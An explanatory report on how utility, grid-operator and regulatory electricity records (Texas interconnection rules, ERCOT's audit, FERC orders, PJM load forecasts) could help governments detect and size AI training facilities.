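# Electricity records as evidence for the oversight of AI training

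## Who keeps electricity records on AI facilities, and why overseers want them

An AI facility is a data center, or a campus of them, that houses chips specialized for artificial intelligence. The chips use a lot of electricity, and several organizations keep records of how the site gets it. A utility studies the site before connecting it, then meters its use and sends bills. The organization that balances the regional grid has to plan for the site's demand. If the site has its own gas turbines, an air-quality agency has to permit them and a pipeline company has to supply the gas. These organizations keep records for their own purposes, which rarely have anything to do with AI.

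Governments and researchers concerned with AI oversight want electricity records because the largest training runs, which produce new models, use thousands of chips for weeks or months. That much computing usually shows up in the utility's records, even if the developer has told no one about the project.

AI training is one of many activities that leave a trace in electricity records. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for members of the U.S. Congress, reports that American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total, excluding cryptocurrency mining. It also cites a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of data-center energy use. That share has probably grown since, but many data centers still do other work.

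### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the size of a site

A megawatt (MW), or one million watts, is a measure of how fast a site is using electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount a site uses if it draws one megawatt for one hour. A thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a thousand of those make a terawatt-hour. The Congressional Research Service describes an AI training experiment in which eight advanced chips drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts for eight hours and used 62 kilowatt-hours, about what multiplying the power by the time gives.

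Overseers need figures in both megawatts and megawatt-hours, because sites with very different power draws can use the same total energy in a year. One estimate in the same briefing is that training a single large model takes 50 GWh. A site that draws 200 MW would use that much in 250 hours, or a little over ten days, while a site that draws 20 MW would need about 104 days.

The sample site used from here on is a hypothetical campus that draws 200 MW at the meter at full load, roughly as much as 160,000 American households. A shell company, which exists only to hold the property and sign contracts, owns the site and has the utility account. An AI developer leases the buildings.

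The 200 MW is the site's peak demand, which is its highest draw in a billing period, usually averaged over a short interval such as 15 minutes. Utilities care about the peak because they have to build lines and transformers big enough for it. Load factor is the average draw divided by the peak. If the sample site's bill for a 30-day month shows a peak of 200 MW and 108,000 MWh of energy, its average draw over the 720 hours is 150 MW and its load factor is 75 percent. Someone who had only the peak would have to guess the load factor. The International Energy Agency assumed 55 percent for a 100 MW data center in a calculation that the Congressional Research Service repeats. That assumption would put the sample site's average draw at 110 MW, which is 40 MW too low.

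Some of the electricity never reaches a computer. The IT load is the power that the computing equipment draws by itself, without cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power of the facility divided by the IT load. At a PUE of 2, which the Congressional Research Service describes as typical of a data center the size of a small room, the sample site would have 100 MW left for computing. At 1.25 it would have 160 MW, and large modern sites are generally closer to that. (Getting from the IT load to an amount of computing takes further assumptions about the chips.)

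A figure in megawatts is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. A market report that the briefing cites put the data-center capacity under construction in North America at 6,350 MW at the end of 2024, counting only IT power, whereas a utility contracts for the whole site's power, including cooling.

### From the power plant to the server hall

The sample site's electricity comes from power plants that may be hundreds of miles away. Their owners report capacity, fuel and output to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. Those reports cannot show who used the power, because the output of all the plants on a grid mixes. Generator records become evidence about one AI facility when the generator serves it directly. Such a generator is behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter, which does not record its output.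 The state or local air agency that permits the turbines and the pipeline company that delivers the gas then hold the useful records.

Transmission lines carry power across a region at high voltage, and a grid operator balances supply and demand. ERCOT is the operator for most of Texas, and PJM covers the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. To do this work, a grid operator holds forecasts of future demand, studies of large new customers, and continuous readings from lines and substations. In areas without a grid operator, such as much of the Southeast, the large utilities balance the system themselves.

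The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards under FERC's supervision. Their records mostly cover the companies that run the grid and contain little about any one customer, though NERC has proposed registering large data centers and cryptocurrency mines in a separate category, "computational load entity." Texas is a partial exception because FERC does not regulate ERCOT's wholesale market, although NERC's standards still apply there.

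A 200 MW customer takes its power at high voltage through a substation, often a new one. Before connecting, it files an interconnection request, an application to connect a new or larger load, and engineers study whether the grid can carry it. Customers big enough to need their own study count as large loads. The threshold is 20 MW under some rules and 50 or 75 MW under others, all below the sample site's 200 MW. Once the site is running, control rooms monitor the substation through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which sends readings every few seconds. Some substations also have instruments that record synchrophasors, time-stamped measurements of voltage and current, many times a second.

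A customer of this size has an interval meter, which records energy use over short periods, often 15 minutes each. The utility keeps the readings with the customer's name, service address and contract. In most of Texas, one company owns the wires and the meter while another sells the power, so the records are in two places.

States regulate retail electricity service. The Congressional Research Service notes that retail rates fall outside federal jurisdiction under the Federal Power Act. The state utility commission (in Texas, the PUCT) holds the rate filings and sometimes the special contracts of large customers. A local board may oversee a city-owned or cooperative utility instead.

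The utility cannot see how power is used past its meter. The owner of a building may measure the power going to each hall and each row of servers, and the tenant has logs of what its chips are doing. The owner and the tenant are often different companies. In a colocation center, for example, a landlord rents out space and power and does not need to know what the tenants compute. At the sample site, the utility's customer is the shell company, and the AI developer's name may not appear in the utility's files. The only records of the computing itself belong to the developer, the party that an overseer wants to check.

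### What verification proposals would do with the records

Most of the thinking about using power data to check on AI comes from work on international agreements, where one country wants to confirm that another is keeping to agreed limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm both that operators are using AI chips as declared and that there are no undeclared uses, at known or hidden data centers. These two tasks apply equally well to a government overseeing companies at home.

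Electricity data looks most promising for finding hidden sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among the methods a country could use without the other side's consent, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by placing devices that measure grid activity. They cite a precedent from economics, where researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would use in-person inspections to follow up on unusually high power draw. It also argues that electricity data is easier to share than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

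In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose "power accounting" for sites that an operator has declared. An inspector calculates how much power the declared number and type of chips should draw and compares that with the site's actual draw. A higher draw than expected suggests undeclared chips. They acknowledge that the method becomes difficult when a building mixes old chips with new ones or AI chips with ordinary servers.

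Scher and Thiergart nonetheless doubt that secret sites can be found through their power use, and would rather track chips from the factory onward. They estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (a common reference chip in this literature) draw about 130 MW, which is hard to hide. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run over distant sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 chips would draw about 6 MW each, roughly as much as 5,500 homes, which they judge too little to reveal a site. That is also well below the lowest of the large-load thresholds. If the split made training 30 percent more expensive, a government set on cheating could afford it. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, on the estimate they use, so a fixed amount of computing gets steadily harder to detect by its power use.

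This is a strong objection to relying on electricity records against a hostile state. It is much weaker at home, and Scher and Thiergart themselves allow that a focus on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. A company that breaks no rule by building at 200 MW has little reason to split its project into 6 MW pieces and accept the penalty, unless a rule puts heavy duties on sites above a certain size. Power monitoring also depends on the utility's cooperation, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, points out. A foreign verifier may never get that cooperation, but a domestic government can at least look for a legal power to demand it.

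Precision is a separate problem. Wasil and colleagues expect that one could convert a facility's total energy use into a rough count of its computations, but warn that such coarse figures may reveal only large violations. Baker and colleagues want much finer data from power sensors inside the data center, perhaps one for every AI chip, or one per server rack if the verifier accepts larger errors. A utility's meter is coarser still, with one reading for a whole building or campus, but it has the advantage of already being installed.

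### Six questions to ask of any record

The records differ so much that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Does the site exist, and where is it? A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, probably an undercount, so the load has plenty of company. At 200 MW there are far fewer candidates, though a large steel mill or aluminum smelter can draw as much.

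2. Who is behind it? For the sample site there are at least two answers, the shell company and the developer that leases the buildings. A record with only the first name on it leaves the overseer looking for a lease, a parent company or a guarantor.

3. How large is it? The number might be the capacity that the customer asked for, the capacity in the contract, the highest draw so far or the IT load. For the sample site, 200 MW at the meter and 160 MW of IT load can both be correct.

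4. When was it powered? Campuses tend to fill up in stages. The sample site might have a contract for 200 MW and be drawing 40 MW in its first winter, and a permit or an approved study gives no date on which the chips came on.

5. How much does it draw over time? A monthly bill yields an average and a peak. Interval readings show whether the site ran steadily or stopped for a week. If the site also runs its own turbines, both leave out whatever the turbines supply to it.

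6. What is it computing? Size is no guide here: *How to Catch a GPU* makes the point that the magnitude of a load does not mark a facility as an AI site, let alone separate training a model from running a finished one for customers. The pattern of the draw may be more informative, since Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, could pick out large training runs in simulated facility power as long as the meter took at least two readings a second. A billing meter with 15-minute intervals stores one number in the time that such a meter takes 1,800.

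## Requests to connect large loads to the grid

An interconnection request is usually the first electricity record of a new AI facility. The customer files it with the local utility, often years before the site reaches full power, and adds details as the plans become definite. By the time the power comes on, the file should contain the site's location, size and schedule, and the name of a party responsible for payment. Texas is a useful example of the full process because a 2025 statute lists facts the customer must disclose, and the state has since tried to check some of them.

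The statute, Senate Bill 6, took effect on June 20, 2025. It covers customers who want 75 MW or more at one site in ERCOT's territory, and it left the details to the state utility commission, the PUCT. The commission published a draft rule, §25.194, in March 2026 and adopted a softer version on September 18 (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). The reported changes are to fees and deadlines, so most of the information the draft required is probably still required, though details may differ.

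### From application to energization

The sample site's shell company would begin by asking the local transmission utility for 200 MW. The March draft required customers to sign an intermediate agreement with the utility before ERCOT would study such a request. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the requirements that accompanied the agreement: studies of the site's soil, water and gas supply, with quarterly updates; progress on state and local permits, including air permits for backup generators; and an energization schedule. This schedule, often called a ramp schedule, gives the megawatts that the customer expects to draw at each date. For the sample site, it might show 40 MW in the first winter and 200 MW two years later. These dates are a fair guide to when the developer expects its chips.

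The type of load is much less informative. ERCOT puts data centers and cryptocurrency mines in the same category, "large computational load," and has no separate category for data centers that train AI models.

The company also has to prove site control, meaning a legal right to use the land. The draft accepted a deed, an option to buy, or a lease that ran at least five years past the date of peak demand. A deed is normally on public file with the county, so an outsider might find it, although it would name the shell company as the owner. The AI developer's lease of the buildings would reveal more, but the shell company can prove site control without it.

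The next step is a deposit, which the draft set at $50,000 per megawatt of requested load, or $10 million for the sample site. It could be paid in cash, by letter of credit or through a guaranty from a company with an investment-grade credit rating. A shell company has no such rating, so if it chose the guaranty, a parent company or perhaps the tenant would have to sign. The signer's name might be the first recognizable one in the utility's file.

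The utility and ERCOT then carry out the grid study. The draft rule set a fee of $100,000 for projects up to 250 MW and $300,000 for larger ones. The final rule sets a flat fee of $100,000, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), which draws on DiGangi's reporting.

Under the draft, the customer had 30 days after ERCOT finished its study to sign an interconnection agreement or lose its place. The agreement fixes the contracted peak demand, and the customer pays all direct costs of its connection, such as a new substation. The contracted figure is better evidence of a site's size than the requested one because the customer is paying for equipment built to match it.

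ERCOT has to authorize a large computational load before it can energize, so a dated record shows when a site may start drawing power. Under the Texas House committee's version of Senate Bill 6, customers get their security back as they meet the milestones in their ramp schedule and keep operating for a period that the commission sets. The draft rule set that period at five years for most of the money. To pay the refunds, the utility has to keep comparing what the customer promised with what it is drawing. The record of that comparison is probably the most useful part of the file for an overseer.

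### Duplicate requests, backup power and the confidentiality clauses

A developer that wants one campus may apply for grid connections in several places and build wherever it gets power first. To reveal these duplicate requests, the committee's version of Senate Bill 6 requires each customer to tell the utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar request" elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details.

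An earlier Senate text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* required customers to disclose similar requests "inside or outside this state." The summary of the enacted law in POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) mentions only requests within Texas. A developer choosing between Texas and Ohio therefore does not have to disclose its Ohio request. The March draft also covered requests by the customer's affiliates, but an AI developer that rents from the shell company is probably not an affiliate. The developer could be negotiating with three other landlords, each with its own request, and no one would have to report that the requests were related.

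The law also requires customers to disclose on-site backup generation if it can supply at least half of the site's demand. For the sample site, the threshold is 100 MW. The utility passes the information to ERCOT, which may order the site to run its generators or reduce its draw in a grid emergency. Under the draft rule, the disclosure included the generators' fuel, any limit on their running hours and the time they need to reach full output.

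Very little of this reaches the public. The committee's version has two confidentiality clauses. One bars utilities from selling or sharing what customers tell them about similar requests, except with the PUCT and ERCOT. The other gives ERCOT access, for transmission planning, to any information that a utility collects under the standards. It also exempts customer-specific or competitively sensitive information obtained this way from the state's public-records law. Utilities may also have signed nondisclosure agreements. The PUCT and ERCOT can therefore see much more than a journalist could, but the first clause makes no exception for a state office set up to oversee AI.

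### Batch Zero

ERCOT used to evaluate each request separately, a process it came to call "lengthy and repetitive" as the number of applicants grew. On June 18, 2026, the PUCT approved a process that studies projects of 75 MW or more in groups, starting with Batch Zero. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT planned to open applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027 and publish a transmission plan for Batch Zero that fall.

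Developers badly wanted to be in the first group, Batch Zero. ERCOT will allocate the grid's current capacity to that group, and projects in later batches may wait years for new lines, according to Webb's *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (2026). Applicants therefore have a reason to make their projects look more advanced than they are.

ERCOT's main defense is the attestation, a formal statement by the customer or an affiliate that the project has met the entry criteria. Most applicants also had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*, another legal briefing, adds that ERCOT may ask for supporting documents and check sites until April 9, 2027, and that it will remove a project if an attestation proves materially false or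 the customer fails to answer in time. These requirements could make the Batch Zero list the closest thing Texas has to a list of large projects that someone intends to build. ERCOT was due to tell utilities on August 7 how it had classified each applicant, but missed the date because of an order from the governor.

### The governor's pause and the audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any of them advance. He complained in his letter that some data centers had ignored an earlier state survey of their water and power use. ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero and said that it would not authorize new computational loads to start drawing power until it had verified them.

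ERCOT split the work into two audits. The first checks the attestations of Batch Zero applicants, whose loads are all 75 MW or more. The second, on community impact, covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more that have not yet energized, whether or not they applied to Batch Zero. It therefore includes sites that Senate Bill 6 does not cover. It collects information on public subsidies, power supply, electricity and water use, cooling and ownership.

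The ownership question matters most for AI oversight. *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that developers had to be ready to document all ownership and controlling interests. At the sample site, this would give ERCOT a record of the shell company's parent, but it might not identify the AI developer, which owns nothing there. The article also notes that the order may not apply to projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that run entirely on their own generators.

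The audit grew from up to 300 projects in mid-August (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*) to more than 400 data centers a month later (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). The survey had more than 250 questions. ERCOT reported a response rate of 93 percent on November 5 and 95 percent by December 3.

ERCOT first promised to publish only aggregate results. It then asked the developers of the 400-odd projects for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that only six had indicated by December 3 that they were open to this. Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, thought the coordinates might be part of the problem and said ERCOT would ask for the county instead. ERCOT plans to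 release the consenting developers' answers in January 2027 and will not name the projects that declined.

About 95 percent of projects answered the state when refusing could cost them their grid connection, but fewer than 2 percent had agreed to let the public see their answers. A government apparently needs some leverage to get this information, and can get a lot of it that way. The response rate measures only whether developers replied. The accuracy of the replies is left to the findings, which ERCOT planned to complete by December 10 and present to the PUCT on December 17. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own data-center moratorium once she takes office in January.

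### The federal orders of June 18, 2026

On the day that Texas approved Batch Zero, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. ERCOT is outside that jurisdiction for this purpose. According to Wilson and Li's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), FERC defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not sharing a connection with a power plant. The Department of Energy had earlier suggested a threshold of 20 MW. Operators may still propose their own definitions.

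FERC wants a standard application and study process, but the applicant is often not the data center. Under these rules, an "eligible customer" applies for transmission service, usually the utility or other supplier that will resell the power. A request for the sample site could therefore reach the grid operator under the name of the local utility, whose customer is a shell company acting for the AI developer.

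The orders would mostly make cost information public. FERC pushed grid operators to post the cost of the network upgrades that large loads require, so that other customers can see whether they are paying for them. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes the replies. MISO, which runs much of the Midwestern grid, proposes a public dashboard. New York's operator would post summaries of upgrades, and SPP, in the central states, would make its transmission expansion plan searchable. An outsider might learn from these that a substation needs expensive work for a new load of a certain size. The postings could omit the customer's name, however, so the outsider would need deeds or building permits to identify the customer.

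New York's reply includes a useful safeguard against developers dividing a project to stay under a threshold. Its 50 MW threshold applies to the combined load at a single site or in close proximity, defined as within two miles and two electrical buses (connection points on the grid). Two neighboring 30 MW buildings could therefore count as one 60 MW load. California's operator would leave local utilities in the lead, which suggests that the detailed files would stay with them.

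PJM has gone furthest toward a list of sites that are already running. According to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, PJM was to start a Large Load Registry on October 12, 2026, in which utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at one site. FERC allowed the registry but rejected PJM's plan to cut off some of those customers first in an emergency. In its reply to the June order, PJM proposes to use a registry to set a baseline for each existing load and to study any increase above it. For a government looking for AI facilities, this would be much better than a queue, since every entry would be an existing customer. However, the registry is meant for grid planning, and utilities send their reports to PJM.

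PJM would also let a customer subtract no more than 50 MW of on-site generation from its grid usage. Suppose the sample site moved to PJM and built 150 MW of turbines. If it could subtract all of their output, it might look like a 50 MW customer. Under the limit, it would look like a 150 MW customer at full load, unless one of PJM's exemptions applied.

All of these replies are proposals, and PJM has asked for some of its changes to take effect in March 2027. FERC did not send an order to utilities outside the six regions, including most of those in the Southeast. It only encouraged them to make similar changes, as RMI, an energy research organization, notes.

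### Why the queue is not a list of facilities

ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of large-load requests in June 2026 and 474 GW by late July, about 90 percent of it from data centers. The highest demand its grid has ever served is 91 GW. *Large Load Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that the total rose from under 72 GW to more than 200 GW during an earlier 11-month period, with 80 projects requesting over 1 GW each.

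Texas officials do not believe the total either. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, 2026). ERCOT's chief executive had said in April that he expected less growth than ERCOT forecast. In a presentation, the commission (2025) used the word "phantom" for load that should stay out of forecasts.

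Duplicate requests are one reason the queue overstates the load developers plan to build. A developer that wants one 200 MW campus and applies at five sites adds 1,000 MW and five locations to the queue. Customers may anonymize their disclosures, so a utility that knows a request has a duplicate may still be unable to identify the duplicate.

Other applicants have land and a plan but no tenant. A place in the queue makes a site easier to sell or lease, so it can be worth applying before anyone has agreed to use the power. The price of applying affects how much an overseer can learn from a request, and the final version of §25.194 lowered that price. The draft would have charged customers a nonrefundable $50,000 per megawatt ($10 million for the sample site) when they signed an interconnection agreement. Novaknown reports that the commission dropped that fee. A customer that withdrew or fell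 six months behind a milestone would also have lost 80 percent of its remaining security. Under the final rule, a customer whose capacity goes unused gets back whatever security remains after it pays what it owes.

One argument for the softer terms is that a developer that stands to lose most of its deposit has a reason to keep a doomed project in the queue. National Law Review suggested in August that larger refunds might help the state shorten the queue. But the utility now has to report unused capacity to ERCOT only after the customer is 24 months behind its schedule, and until then an abandoned project can look like a late one.

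A project that gets built may still not match its request. The best-known AI campus in Texas, at Abilene, has opened in stages. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the campus's eight buildings had been delivered, which the research group Epoch AI converts to 618 MW. Epoch estimates that the last two came online around November 1, but Oracle has not confirmed this. Kern's account of the campus therefore relies on an investor briefing and an outside estimate for facts that the utility's file should already contain. The queue also omits sites with no grid connection, such as the gas plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft.

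ERCOT's public statements do not include a measured completion rate, which would show how far to discount the total. ERCOT has said that not all requests result in built projects and that most expect to be operating by 2030, which is a summary of the applicants' own plans. Measuring the rate would require taking all the requests from one year and counting how many megawatts were in use several years later. It is too early to do that for most of this queue. Most of the projects in Henry's count were scheduled to start by the second quarter of 2028. If one of them never draws any power, its utility does not have to tell ERCOT for another 24 months under the final rule, which could be as late as mid-2030.

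## Demand forecasts by utilities and grid operators

Utilities would build far too many lines and substations if they built for every request in their queues, so each year they and grid operators estimate how much of the queue will turn into demand, and when. They draw on customer files that outsiders cannot see, so their forecasts include an informed guess about which projects are real. The public usually sees only a total for a whole utility territory, or zone. How much outsiders can learn from it about one AI facility depends mostly on how many others are in the zone.

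### How a forecast is built

Forecasters start with a baseline, a statistical estimate of what ordinary customers will use given the weather, the economy and the appliances they own. For its January load forecast report, PJM (2026) used separate models for homes, businesses and industry, fitted to data from 2015 to 2024. It ran the forecast under 403 weather scenarios and bought separate estimates for electric vehicles, rooftop solar and batteries.

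A forecasting model that extends past trends has no trend to extend for a 200 MW campus in an area with no data centers, so forecasters add such projects as separate blocks of load. In a zone that already has data centers, this could count the same growth twice, once in the trend and once in the blocks. PJM (2026) says in a presentation that it removes existing data-center load from its historical data before estimating the model, then adds the full accepted amount back at the end.

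The blocks are smaller than the customers' requests because forecasters discount the requests. PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025) calls a project "firm" if it has either an electric service obligation, which binds the customer to build and pay, or a construction commitment, which binds the utility to build the equipment. It calls all other projects "non-firm." Mooney, a PJM planner, lists the usual discounts in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (2025). Forecasters assume that a site will draw 70 percent of its requested capacity and take at least three years to reach that level. They leave out non-firm projects before 2030 and count them at half from then on.

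Suppose a zone has a baseline of 2,000 MW for the summer of 2030 and three planned data centers. The sample site, moved to PJM for this example, has a signed contract and opens in summer 2027. Project B also has a contract and opens in summer 2029. Project C's developer has paid only for a study and hopes to open the site in summer 2028. The arithmetic below assumes that each site fills up evenly over three years.

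| Project | Requested | At 70% utilization | Ramp completed by summer 2030 | Weight | In the 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample site | 200 MW | 140 MW | all | 100% | 140 MW |
| Project B | 300 MW | 210 MW | one third | 100% | 70 MW |
| Project C | 600 MW | 420 MW | two thirds | 50% | 140 MW |

The requests total 1,100 MW but add 350 MW to the zone's forecast, bringing it to 2,350 MW. The sample site and Project C add the same amount, although one is three times the size of the other and may never be built.

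The forecast for 2029 would include only 93 MW, all from the sample site. The additions therefore grow by 257 MW in one year. More than half of that growth, 140 MW, does not indicate construction, because it comes from Project C, which has no contract and enters the forecast because the year is 2030.

### PJM's large-load adjustments

Each July, PJM asks utilities to submit these blocks of demand, which it calls "large load adjustments," and it publishes the forecast in January. It normally considers a request if its loads total at least 50 MW. For the January 2026 forecast, utilities could use any reasonable method to estimate the adjustments. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), the state's consumer advocate, objected that utilities' standards for including a project varied widely and that outsiders did not know the details.

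According to Mooney's summary, utilities owned by Exelon, including ComEd in the Chicago area, assumed that sites would take five or eight years to reach full demand, while PJM applied a minimum of three years in many other zones. Two years after opening, the sample site would count as 56 MW under a five-year ramp and 93 MW under a three-year one. Differences between zones' forecasts can therefore reflect different methods as well as different amounts of construction.

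PJM allowed only firm projects to affect its capacity auction, in which it buys commitments from power plants for a future year. The non-firm projects came to far more than PJM thought plausible. It estimated that its region had about 40 percent of data centers in 2025 and, after looking at national projections, that the region could support up to about 30 GW of growth by 2030. It then scaled down the non-firm projects in most zones to fit that limit. A project's contribution to the forecast can therefore shrink because developers in other zones have asked for more power. Modo Energy, an analytics company, estimates that utilities originally requested roughly 60 GW for 2030 and that PJM accepted 34 GW.

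PJM asked for much more detail for the forecast due in January 2027. *Updated Large Load Adjustment Request Template* (Mooney, 2026) presented the new form in June. It has one page for existing sites and another for planned ones. For an existing site, the utility gives the customer or owner, the physical location, the total capacity, and the demand in the first and most recent months of operation. For a planned site, it reports any opposition to the permits, whether the customer has posted a deposit, and the probability that the project will go ahead. The form identifies data centers but has no entry for AI, and for the sample site, the customer named would be the shell company. An overseer with a completed set of these forms would still know where the large sites in PJM's region are and how much power they draw.

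Amendments to PJM's *Manual 19* (2026), which covers load forecasting, give PJM more ways to check the forms. Utilities must ask customers about duplicate requests and give state regulators a chance to comment. PJM may reject or discount a request that leaves out customer-level data, though sharing the data must not conflict with state law. PJM (2026) told Ohio legislators that utilities' nondisclosure agreements must now let the utilities share information with PJM.

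PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to make an independent forecast. Stover and Patria (2026), who lead that work, describe a method that combines information about individual projects with an analysis of the whole market. If a utility's total falls within the consultant's range of uncertainty, PJM will average the estimates. If the total is above the range, PJM will set it aside.

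PJM publishes very little of the detail it receives. The amended manual limits disclosure of site-level and customer-level data and requires PJM to aggregate or anonymize anything it releases. For each zone and year, Table B-9b of the forecast gives the total load associated with the adjustments, and Table B-9 gives only the amount beyond what the baseline already contains. PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page also has the utilities' presentations and a spreadsheet of the capacity and demand they requested.

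### ERCOT's forecast and §25.370

ERCOT has the same problem on a larger scale. Senate Bill 6 made the Public Utility Commission of Texas responsible for deciding which of these loads belong in ERCOT's forecast. In October 2025, the commission described a proposed rule that would include a load in the forecast only if it had a signed interconnection agreement or a letter from an officer of the transmission utility. The officer would have to support the letter with evidence such as the customer's financial commitments, control of the site and disclosure of duplicate requests. At the time, the commission expected to adopt a final version by March 2026.

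The rule, §25.370, reportedly applies to loads of 10 MW or more, so it would cover sites far below Senate Bill 6's 75 MW threshold, including some of the clusters in a training run split across sites. ERCOT also reportedly reduces the utilities' figures because some sites open late and some customers draw less power than they request.

A utility has more discretion under the officer's letter than under PJM's test. PJM's forecast would include none of Project C's demand for the years before 2030, because the project has no contract. In Texas, an officer who found the developer's evidence convincing could apparently include the project in the forecast for 2028. An overseer could at least ask the named officer about the project and request the file of evidence.

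### What a zone's total shows about one site

Duquesne Light, the utility for the Pittsburgh area, first requested an adjustment in the 2026 forecast. Mooney's summary refers to one "project" there, a data center without a firm commitment, so the whole adjustment probably comes from a single site. The accuracy report PJM (2026) posted in May charts the zone's adjustment on a scale from 50 to 80 MW. If the adjustment levels off near 80 MW, an outsider can reverse the discounts to estimate the requested capacity. Dividing 80 by 0.5 removes the discount for uncertainty, and dividing the result by 0.7 gives about 229 MW. This is consistent with Mooney's earlier chart of the request, whose scale ends at 300 MW.

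That would make the site slightly larger than the sample site. Probably few proposals around Pittsburgh are that size, so zoning applications or local news might be enough to find it. The forecast gives no address or owner, and the project is non-firm, so it may never be built. The calculation will also be less reliable from the next forecast on, because PJM plans to average utilities' figures with the consultant's.

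In its accuracy report, PJM withholds the July 2025 data-center load for Baltimore Gas & Electric because all of it is "attributable to a single large load customer," so publishing the total would disclose that customer's load. But the same page shows PJM's forecast for the zone that month, 12 MW. If the forecast was for the same customer, it gives readers a rough idea of the withheld number.

In Northern Virginia, by contrast, the sample site would be a small share of data-center load. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion Energy's data-center practice, called the region the largest data-center market in the world. He told PJM that the data centers Dominion serves reached a coincident peak of 4 GW in 2025 (their highest combined draw at one moment). PJM put data-center load for the whole Dominion zone, which includes several electric cooperatives, at 5,563 MW in July 2025. The sample site,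 at 140 MW, would account for 2.5 percent of that load and would be one campus among hundreds of buildings.

New projects do not stand out there either. Ghosh (2026), in a presentation on Dominion's forecasting, reports about ten new large-load requests a month, totaling 2 to 3 GW. The average request is 200 to 300 MW, so the sample site would look ordinary. Dominion also uses a model to forecast the industry's demand. PJM accepts this forecast as firm because it does not exceed the total demand of projects with contracts or construction commitments. One site could drop out of the contracts without visibly changing the forecast.

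PJM publishes separate charts for Dominion and the cooperatives in its zone, which narrows the search a little. Growth is also shifting to places where individual sites are easier to see. Dominion had 68 percent of the data-center load that utilities reported to PJM for July 2025, but PJM expects Dominion's share to fall to about 36 percent in 2030.

### Forecasts against the load that arrived

Only a few zones have figures for checking PJM's forecasts. The accuracy report compares July 2025 peaks with the forecast PJM published that January.

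| Zone | Forecast for July 2025 | Reported peak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +12% |
| American Electric Power (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −2% |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 546 MW | 623 MW | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW | −12% |

Across the four zones, the reported load was about 8 percent above the forecast. That is a good result for planning, but the error is large enough that it could include the load of an undeclared campus. In the Dominion zone alone, the error was 593 MW, more than four times the load the sample site would add.

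The comparison is also an easy test, because six months ahead a utility knows which buildings are nearly finished. An overseer would want to know how many of the projects forecast for 2030 will exist. The utilities supplied the actual loads, and Boyd's *Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026) warns that the older forecasts may include more than data centers. PJM had also forecast 93 MW for PPL in Pennsylvania and 56 MW for ATSI, a zone of FirstEnergy utilities. The report has no historical data for either, so the comparison would not show whether their sites failed to open. PJM plans to repeat the comparison every spring, which should eventually allow a test over longer periods.

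Over several years, PJM's forecasts have changed far more than these errors suggest. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* notes that in 2021 PJM expected summer peak demand to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the following decade. The 2026 forecast puts growth at 3.6 percent a year. The queue tends to overstate demand because it includes projects that never get built, but a forecast can also understate demand by missing a building boom.

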